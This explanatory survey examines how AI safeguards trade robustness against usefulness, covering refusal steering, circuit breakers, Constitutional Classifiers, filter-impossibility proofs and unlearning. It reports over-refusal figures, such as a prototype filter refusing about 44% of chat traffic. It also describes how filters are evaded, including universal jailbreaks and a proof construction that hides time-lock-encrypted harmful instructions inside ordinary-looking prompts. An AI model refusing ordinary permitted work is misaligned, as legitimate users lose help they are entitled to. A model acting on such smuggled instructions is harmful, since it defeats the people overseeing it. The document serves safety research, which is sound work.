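Some users are refused more often than these rates suggest, because the rates exclude refusals by separate classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one outside evaluation of Claude Fable 5, which has such classifiers, nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

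### Steering a model's internal activations

A developer can also make a model refuse without retraining it. In activation steering, the developer runs pairs of contrasting texts through the model, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, and records the differences in its internal activations. The developer then computes a vector from these differences and adds it to the activations whenever the model runs. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives how the benefit to alignment and the harm to helpfulness should depend on the vector's size, r.

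They score behaviour from −1, if every answer is harmful, to +1, if none is. Let B₀ be the score without steering. Their first theorem guarantees a score of at least

tanh(cr + arctanh B₀)

where c is a positive constant that depends on the model and the vector. The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1, so the guarantee first rises in proportion to r and then flattens. The theorem assumes that a flat boundary separates the model's internal representations of good and bad answers, and that steering consistently pushes towards the good side.

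Helpfulness is the probability P of answering an unrelated question correctly. Here Wolf and colleagues assume that steering acts as random noise, raising the scores of some likely answers and lowering others without regard to which is correct. Their second theorem then gives, with high probability,

P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a(1 + k²r²/2)]

P₀ is the probability without steering, k measures how much noise the vector adds, and a is a number below 1 that reflects how loose the bound is.

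A simplified example shows why the loss is quadratic. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and two wrong answers 10% each. Noise of size x multiplies one wrong answer's weight by eˣ and divides the other's by the same amount. The increase is slightly larger than the decrease, so the wrong answers gain total weight, and for small x this gain is proportional to x². With x = 0.1, the right answer's probability falls by 0.08 percentage points. Doubling x to 0.2 quadruples the loss to 0.32 points, while the gain in behaviour only doubles.

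A weak intervention should improve behaviour with very little loss of usefulness, while a strong one should gain less and lose more. In tests on two versions of Llama 2 13B, an intervention of strength 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's behaviour, and accuracy on knowledge questions fell only moderately. The measured losses followed the predicted curve.

For weak steering, though, the second theorem doesn't prove any loss. Wolf and colleagues found that a was at most about 0.5. At a = 0.5, the upper limit on P stays above the original P₀ until kr exceeds about 1.4. With the values of k they fitted to their data (0.33 to 0.66), kr reaches 1.4 at a strength r between about 2.1 and 4.3. Below that strength, the evidence for the quadratic loss is experimental.

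The first theorem also helps to estimate roughly how much usefulness would be lost by withstanding stronger attacks. If an attack lowers the behaviour score to −0.99, steering must supply cr = 2.65 to guarantee a return to zero. If the attack lowers it to −0.9999, steering must supply 4.95, nearly twice as much. If the loss grows with the square of cr, it would be about 3.5 times as large.

None of this shows that refusal training requires a tradeoff. Wolf and colleagues note that fine-tuning makes many small changes, which needn't add random noise to unrelated abilities. This kind of steering also applies the same adjustment to every request, including questions about algebra, so a method that interferes only with harmful answers could avoid much of the loss.

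### Making the same refusals harder to bypass

Most of the evidence on refusal training shows how much usefulness models lose when they learn to refuse, not whether they lose more when their refusals are made harder to bypass. Huang and colleagues, for example, compared models that mostly complied with models that mostly refused. To isolate the effect of robustness, researchers would start with a model that already refuses and make its refusals harder to bypass, while keeping its replies to ordinary requests the same.

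Zou and colleagues come closest to this with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal activations when it begins to produce something harmful. They train the model on two sets of text:

- On harmful answers, training pushes the new activations to be unrelated to the original model's. It penalises their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
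- On harmless conversations and examples of proper refusals, it penalises any distance between the new activations and the original ones.

An attacker may still get the model to start a harmful answer, but the model no longer produces the activations needed to continue, and the text tends to become incoherent or turn into a refusal. The method targets the harmful answer itself, so it doesn't need examples of each attack.

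Zou and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaging over direct requests and nine kinds of attack. MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10, and the last column is based on real user conversations.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |
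| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |

Capability barely changed, which is strong evidence that this level of robustness doesn't require a large loss of capability. However, Llama refused harmless requests nearly three times as often. An earlier Mistral model, adversarially trained against one type of attack, scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench and still failed 31.7% of the time, though it started from a less fully trained model, which may explain part of its low score.

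It is unclear how much of that increase was necessary for robustness. Circuit breakers also cut Llama's compliance with direct harmful requests from 12.4% to 1.2%, so the model became stricter even when nobody was attacking it. Mistral's compliance fell from 57.8% to 4.9%, which means that much of the training taught it to refuse even direct requests. Leaving the examples of proper refusals out of Llama's training made it more robust but less capable. This suggests a tradeoff within the method, but it doesn't show that other methods must share it.

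The robustness figures from Zou and colleagues also cover only single-turn conversations. Protection was weaker for kinds of harm that differed from the training examples. Attacks on the model's numerical inputs, which require access to the weights, still succeeded 9.6% of the time against Llama. A new attack designed around the defence might succeed more often.

Latent adversarial training applies the adversarial training used for image classifiers to a language model's activations. At each step, the program searches for a small change to the activations that makes a harmful answer most likely, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. Further training on harmless requests preserves the model's other abilities. Many prompts can produce similar activations, so the method may protect against attacks that nobody has written yet.

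The method limits the size of the change to the activations, much as ε limits the change to an image. To help separate the two problems, a developer could train several copies of a model on the same requests and refusals, varying only this limit, then compare their capability and over-refusal. A large enough change could make the activations for a harmful request look like those for a harmless one. Training the model to refuse in that state would probably make it refuse the harmless request too, which is the same overlap problem as in image classification. Developers would have to measure how much robustness they can add before that happens.

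## Filters on prompts and answers

A filter is a separate program that decides whether to refuse a request, so a developer can add or change it without retraining the model. This avoids the damage to reasoning that Huang and colleagues measured after refusal training. But filters block some harmless requests and use extra compute.

### Where to set the threshold

A typical filter gives each request or answer a score and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. As a simplified example, suppose the scores of harmless items follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful items follow the same curve shifted up by d. A larger d means the filter is better at telling the two apart. To block only 0.1% of harmless items, the developer must set the threshold at 3.09.

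| d | Threshold | Harmless items blocked | Harmful items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.09 | 14% | 97% |
| 5 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 97% |

When d is 3, the developer must block 14% of harmless items to catch 97% of harmful ones. Improving the classifier until d is 5 cuts that 14% to 0.1% at the same detection rate. This improvement shifts the Pareto frontier, whereas lowering the threshold moves the developer along it.

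An attacker tries to lower the score of a harmful request. If d is 5 and a disguise lowers the score by 2, the detection rate falls from 97% to 46%. The developer could lower the threshold by 2 to get back to 97%, but would then block 14% of harmless requests. The developer could instead train the classifier to recognise the disguise, which might not affect harmless requests at all.

The attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, 25 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. On a hosted model, the developer can ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

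### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They focused on these because a non-expert would need many correct answers to build a weapon and couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong.

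The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each topic, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. The developers then fine-tune two classifiers on the results, along with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

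One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read the answer as it is written instead of waiting for the whole text to be checked.

In a bug bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. No report contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One seemed to, but Sharma and colleagues traced its apparent success to a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the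 classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, however, reports that the bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak.

The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. At that rate, someone who needed ten such answers would get all ten about 0.6% of the time, if the chances were independent. Real projects don't fit this simple model, and partial answers can help too.

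However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The 0.38% refusal rate that people usually quote is for a different version.

| Version | Harmless traffic refused | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four kinds of weapon | About 44% of all traffic | Thousands of hours of human attacks |
| Improved version, all four kinds | About 1.74% | Sample of prompts from the earlier human attacks |
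| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | Automated attacks |

The version with the 0.38% increase in refusals blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It took 23.7% more compute to run. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so 0.38% is only about 19 of them. Refusals increased more for questions about chemistry.

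These results don't show that a filter can withstand thousands of hours of human attack while refusing only 0.38% of traffic. The second version comes closest, since it did better than the prototype on the recorded attacks and refused far less. But people had designed those attacks to beat the prototype, and might have found others that beat the second version.

There is better evidence that training can improve the tradeoff. Sharma and colleagues held the false positive rate fixed and found that detection generally rose with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise in that data. In the threshold example, this corresponds to a larger d.

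### What evading a filter does to the answers

Anthropic later found attacks that could get past this design, but the attacks made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. An attacker who relies on these answers in a laboratory would make many more mistakes, even though the filter blocked nothing.

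This does offer protection, but a developer can't count on it. Because the two attacks differed so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find others that do less damage. A more capable model might also handle the same disguises better.

### The 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues made three main changes. First, they replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. An answer that looks harmless by itself can be plainly harmful as a reply to a particular question. The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to check the answers.

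They then arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because they lead only to a second check. It uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The cascade needed 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although newer models and more efficient software accounted for much of the saving.

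Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses activations that the guarded model has already computed. The probability of harm is

p = σ(w·a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion.

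Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph, and a probe that learned to flag that paragraph would also flag harmless answers that began the same way. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get z, then weight the error at each position in proportion to eᶻ. A position with z = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

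In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier. Blocking then depends on a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, with blocking turned off, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

They also paid people to attack each design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

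| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

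The final system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the separate classifiers. If the separate classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as they did in 2025, the final system would add less than 1%.

The robustness figures are based on very few vulnerabilities. At the old rate, attackers would have found about four in the exchange classifier, so finding two could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is more convincing evidence of improvement. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems, replacing half of the questions, raising the maximum reward and giving attackers sample questions with the grading criteria.

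Most of the fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, came from changes other than the new design, since Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

Attackers found weaknesses in every system. Four attacks on the separate classifiers and one on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight answers from the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They did find one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

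### Why robustness rose while costs fell

Neither the exchange classifier nor the cascade requires more refusals. The exchange classifier has more information than either of the classifiers it replaced, so it can recognize some harmful answers that used to look harmless. The cascade saves compute by using the more compute-intensive classifier only on exchanges where it is likely to matter.

The probe also helps because averaging two classifiers' scores works best when they make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than those of two separate classifiers did with each other. In the threshold example, suppose two classifiers each have a d of 3 and make unrelated errors. Averaging their scores raises the effective d to 3√2, or about 4.2. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the pair catches 88% of harmful items,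 while either alone catches 46%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would catch only 65%.

At least part of the tradeoff in the 2025 system depended on the method used. Cunningham and colleagues built a more robust system that used less compute and refused no more ordinary traffic than the old design did. Their results don't show how far refusals can be reduced for questions that serve both vaccine research and weapons work.

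### Who bears the refusals

An average over all traffic can hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from professional virologists, and all of the filter's false alarms fall on them. A flag rate of 0.05% would then block half of their requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, so false alarms are unlikely to be evenly spread.

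A more recent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, and only a few trusted partners received Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters flag a request, a less capable model can answer instead. The user still gets a reply, so counting only refusals could miss the loss of quality.

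*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that before the launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Most of these were science questions. That rate is 160 times the 0.05% Cunningham and colleagues measured, but the filters were different, and benchmark tasks are much harder and more scientific than everyday traffic. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

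Anthropic has since both loosened and tightened the filters. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and that Fable 5 returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block attacks that nobody has tried yet.

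In August, Anthropic made its biology filters less restrictive. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. People who ask about lab results, symptoms or school biology should notice the difference most. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the filters still block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

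We can't tell from an 85% reduction how many biology questions still trigger a fallback. We also can't tell whether Anthropic improved the classifier or just made it more lenient without knowing how many attacks the updated filter misses. Still, Anthropic apparently had a lot of room to reduce false alarms on everyday questions, which few attackers would need to ask. Virology is harder because harmless and harmful requests can be identical, though giving trusted partners a version with fewer safeguards avoids that problem.

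### Proofs that some models cannot be filtered

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some language models can defeat every filter of certain kinds. Their first theorem concerns filters on prompts and has four main premises:

- Harmless users write varied prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- The filter can query the model during training, but can't inspect its weights or activations when screening prompts.
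- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation.

The proof uses a puzzle in which the solver has to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The result is

r^(2^t) mod n

The creator of the puzzle chose n by multiplying two primes, and can use them to take a shortcut. If n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, for example, the solver has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The creator calculates (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 20 to get a remainder of 4, and finds 2⁴ = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the creator can make the solver's task take as long as they want. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that a solver who doesn't know the primes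 can't speed it up much, even with many computers working in parallel.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that only the solution to a puzzle can decrypt it. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. The attacker then generates an ordinary-looking prompt with a language model, using these bits instead of random ones to choose the words, much as an undetectable watermark does. The guarded model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

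A filter in this position can't detect the difference between harmless and harmful prompts, so it would have to block both at nearly the same rate. The same would happen if a researcher and an attacker typed identical questions, but then there would be no difference to detect.

The other three theorems assume more about the model or the harm, and so rule out more powerful filters. A filter is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

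| Theorem | What the filter reads | Filters ruled out | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| 2 | Prompt | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist; attacker and model share a secret key |
| 3 | Prompt | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists; the model holds a private key and the attacker knows the matching public key |
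| 4 | Prompt and answer | All efficient filters, even those slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist; the harm itself is hard to recognise |

A fifth theorem connects watermarking with filters that rewrite prompts. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The refutation doesn't by itself undermine these cryptographic assumptions, because an algorithm that solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential but more than polynomial time needn't break one-way functions, public-key encryption or time-lock puzzles.

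### Do the premises describe real filters?

Ball and colleagues justify the gap in speed by arguing that a developer with a filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes a very large gap. It covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε below 1. If ε were one half and t were a trillion, the filter would be limited to roughly a million steps. A filter made from a smaller model of the same family is probably only several times faster than the model it guards.

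The theorems also prove only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that their models' behavior is contrived, since ordinary training does not reward a model for searching prompts for encrypted instructions. But they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The second and third theorems seem most relevant to models from an untrusted developer, who could have planted a key deliberately.

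Theorem 4 depends on a kind of harm that the filter can't recognise by reading the answer. In the proof, someone has to solve a time-lock puzzle to find out whether the answer is harmful. Ball and colleagues suggest a more realistic case, in which an AI writes a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. The worry is reasonable for advice whose consequences are hard to predict. It applies less to weapon instructions, because the attacker has to understand and use them, and a capable filter can usually understand them too.

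Anthropic's results therefore don't contradict the proofs. The company tested filters on models it had trained itself, against people looking for ordinary prompting attacks. Its final system also violates one of the proofs' premises, because the probe reads the guarded model's activations. If a model decrypted a hidden instruction, the activations would have to contain some trace of it. A simple probe might not detect that trace, but the theorems don't rule out a filter that does. Ball and colleagues conclude only that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety.

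### Filters that choose among a few answers

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) makes a broader argument about ordinary models. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never impossible, and that a filter can query the model at most q times per prompt before choosing one of its answers. They argue that the share of harmful answers then can't fall below some positive number c_q.

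The result depends on requiring the filter to return one of the model's q answers. If all of them are harmful, the filter has nothing safe to return. A filter that could send a fixed refusal instead would never have to return a harmful answer. One that always refused would reduce the harm to zero, though it would be useless. So the argument doesn't rule out complete protection.

The limit can also be extremely small. Suppose each answer has a 42% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and the filter recognises harm perfectly. With 16 answers to choose from, the chance that all are harmful is about one in a million. Dutt and colleagues give a second limit, for filters that learn only summary statistics about the model's answers. Residual harm must then be at least proportional to d/m, where d now measures the complexity of the possible kinds of harm and m is the number of queries.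 This limit also shrinks as the filter makes more queries.

In their experiments, the share of harmful answers levelled off much higher. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16, and only to 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then to 9% with the same numbers of queries.

These filters mostly chose answers by looking for suspicious keywords, and Dutt and colleagues also used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. The remaining harm may come from filters choosing answers badly, from prompts that nearly always produced harmful answers, or from errors in the labels. A filter with a better classifier, or one that could refuse, might have reduced harm much more with the same number of queries. The experiments also didn't measure how useful the chosen answers were, so they can't show how much usefulness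 would be lost by reducing harm further.

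## Unlearning and damage to related knowledge

Filters and refusal training are meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's answers, but they leave it in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from a trained model, so that an attacker who gets past the other protections has little to gain. This is difficult because a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject is mixed up with its knowledge of harmless ones.

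### A set to forget and a set to retain

To unlearn a subject, a developer prepares two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as passages about enhancing pathogens. The retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as general biology. The developer then fine-tunes the model to minimise a loss, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, write in general form as

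loss = λ_F L_F + λ_R L_R

L_F is small when the model fails on the forget set, and L_R is small when it behaves as before on the retain set. The two λs are weights that the developer chooses. Raising λ_R protects usefulness but tends to leave more of the unwanted knowledge in place.

The simplest forget loss, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the forget set as badly as possible. Singh and colleagues used it without a retain loss to remove 100 historical facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model lost all the facts, but it also stopped answering any related questions, and its MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 23.4%, about what guessing would give. With a retain loss, the score fell only to 57.5%.

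Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give its losses in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. In outline:

1. The developer picks a layer of the model, draws a random direction u and chooses a number c that sets its length.
2. The training program runs the model on text from the forget set and computes ‖h − c·u‖², the squared distance between the activations h at each token and the fixed target c·u.
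3. It runs the model on text from the retain set and computes how far the activations have moved from those of the original model.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two, and repeats until the model does little better than guessing on questions about the forget set.

Text about pathogens then produces roughly the same meaningless activations whatever its specific content, so the later layers receive little usable information. Activations for text that resembles the retain set should stay almost unchanged.

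RMU can do a lot of damage to knowledge outside the forget set. Xiao and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with 144 questions from WMDP-Bio. Accuracy on those questions fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 65.1% to 45.5%. To test relearning, they had split the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible before unlearning both. When they then fine-tuned the model on the larger part, accuracy on the smaller part rose to 49.8%. Since the fine-tuning text didn't contain those answers, much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

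### Entanglement

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that for many subjects, even a better method could not avoid the damage. They studied image generators, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at one layer halfway through this process and averaged them into a single list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The points for all prompts that produce a horse make up the horse region.

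The donkey region overlaps with it. To measure such overlap, Wang and colleagues thicken every region by a small distance ρ and define the entanglement coefficient of a target concept as

κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover) / (volume of the target's region)

κ ranges from 0, when the target shares none of its region with related concepts, to 1, when it shares all of it. Nobody can compute the volumes of these regions directly, so the researchers estimated κ from 50 prompts per concept. For "horse", they counted how many points had a point from a related concept at least as close as horse points typically are to each other. The share was 81%, and "mare" alone accounted for 78%. For "castle" the share was 27%, because "fortress", "palace" and four other neighbours each covered only 5% to 12% of the region.

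They then define the two goals:

- Unlearning is ε-robust if, for every possible prompt, the chance that the picture contains the target is at most ε.
- It achieves γ-preservation if prompts for other concepts produce activations that have moved by less than γ on average.

The proof has two stated assumptions. The first, smoothness, is that moving the activations by a distance x changes the chance that the picture contains a given concept by at most L·x, for some constant L. The second, minimum displacement, is that robust unlearning must move the activations of every prompt in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

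Suppose a prompt always produced a horse before unlearning and now does so with probability at most ε. The probability has changed by at least 1 − ε, so by smoothness the activations have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the prompts for other concepts lies in the overlap and moves just as far, the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L. Preservation therefore requires

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

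With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.81 × 0.9/L = 0.729/L for "horse" and 0.27 × 0.9/L = 0.243/L for "castle". If L is the same for both, the minimum disturbance to other concepts is three times as large when erasing horses as when erasing castles. Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174, which gives minimum movements of 4.2 for horses and 1.4 for castles. For comparison, six existing methods moved the horse prompts themselves by about 6 to 16.

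### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" as targets. Some prompts named the target, while indirect ones only suggested it, for example by describing a jockey at a racetrack to suggest a horse. They scored neighbour preservation by how often a classifier still recognised pictures of related concepts, with 100 meaning no loss. The table shows averages for six of the methods.

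| Method | Target absent when named | Target appears from indirect prompts | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 58.7% | 100 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0 |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5 |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1 |

STEREO searches for inputs that bring the target back, then suppresses everything those inputs have in common. It erased the targets almost completely but ruined most pictures of neighbouring concepts. SEOT adjusts how the model represents the prompt, without changing the weights. It preserved the neighbours much better, but nearly a quarter of indirect prompts still produced the target. None of the thirteen methods scored both above 90% on named targets and above 80% on neighbours.

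But the same results show that much of STEREO's damage was unnecessary. SLD blocked more targets than STEREO on indirect prompts and preserved neighbours more than three times as well. UCE also did better than SEOT on both measures, though slightly worse when the prompt named the target.

The evidence that damage grows with κ is mixed. After STEREO, neighbour preservation was 32.0 for "castle", 14.7 for "horse" and 1.8 for "dog", which has the highest κ of the five. The neighbours' activations moved 3.1 times as far for "horse" as for "castle", almost exactly the ratio predicted from their κ values of 0.81 and 0.27. However, the researchers measured this movement at a different layer, where κ was 0.61 for "horse" and 0.39 for "castle", a ratio of only 1.6. "Cat" had a lower κ than "castle" at that layer (0.36), yet its neighbours moved as far as those of "horse". The close match may therefore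 be a coincidence.

Wang and colleagues also tested four methods on five more targets, with κ between 0.37 and 0.83. As κ rose, average preservation fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. In these experiments, the method mattered far more than the target.

### Does the bound apply to every method?

Wang and colleagues present the bound as a limit on any unlearning method that satisfies their assumptions. The least well-supported assumption is minimum displacement. It is reasonable for prompts that used to produce horses, where it follows from smoothness. The proof extends it to donkey prompts whose activations lie near those of horse prompts, on the grounds that nearby points must move by similar amounts.

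But the two prompts can't be identical throughout the network, since the original model drew a horse for one and a donkey for the other. An unlearning method could in principle use the remaining differences to change the first prompt's activations and leave the second's alone. The measurements show that existing methods disturb neighbours, but they don't establish that every possible method must. STEREO moved neighbours further than the target, while TRUST moved horse prompts by 15.8 on average, related prompts by 8.8 and unrelated prompts by 3.1.

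A filter shows how the bound's assumptions can fail. Suppose the original model finishes each picture, and a separate program discards it if an accurate classifier detects a horse. Horses rarely get through, yet the model's activations don't change. This breaks the smoothness assumption, because the chance of a horse changes without any change at the measured layer, so the bound doesn't apply. An attacker with the weights could delete the filter, so it can't replace unlearning, but a method built into the weights might also avoid the bound by acting at a later layer.

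The proof's third assumption is that at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts falls in the overlap. But for "horse", κ is the share of the horse region that other concepts cover, which is a poor guide to the share of other concepts' prompts that lie in that region. The researchers' vocabulary has 64 concepts besides "horse". If only its seven neighbours overlap with it, and each concept gets the same number of prompts, at most 7/64, or 11%, of those prompts can fall in the overlap, whereas the formula uses 81%. The assumption is more plausible if the average covers only close neighbours, but even then the two shares can differ.

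Finally, γ measures movement, not lost usefulness. Smoothness limits how much harm a given movement can do, but doesn't imply that it does any.

The bound therefore doesn't prove that all methods must face the tradeoff, but it is a plausible explanation of why present methods damage related concepts. κ may also be a useful warning that a subject will be hard to remove without this damage, though it depends on the model and on when in the generation process it is measured, as well as on the subject. For "castle", κ was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in the newer SDXL. It was 0.77 in v1.4 when measured earlier in the generation process.

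### From horses to virology

Wang and colleagues tested only everyday objects in image models, so their results aren't direct evidence about knowledge of pathogens in language models. The general idea may still apply, since language models also represent related subjects in similar ways, but biology adds a different kind of overlap.

A good enough unlearning method might remove a model's knowledge of horses without damaging its knowledge of donkeys. But no method can remove a single dual-use fact for attackers and keep it for legitimate users. A model that can no longer explain to an attacker how a virus enters human cells can't explain it to a vaccine designer either.

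A model that has forgotten a fact may be able to deduce it from others that it still knows. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, describe a stricter goal called deep unlearning, which requires developers to prevent this deduction. To meet it, a developer may have to remove supporting facts that are harmless by themselves, and may have to remove more of them when the model is better at reasoning.

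### A benchmark that no method passed

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and RMU, on three language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The material to be forgotten came from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. The researchers asked the models direct questions about a fact and questions that require several steps of reasoning involving the same fact. For example, instead of asking for a person's nationality, they might ask which continent the person's country is in.

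Some of these routes were much harder to block than others. After unlearning with a method called Task Vector, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell by 63.5% on questions that require following a simple chain of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence to a false premise.

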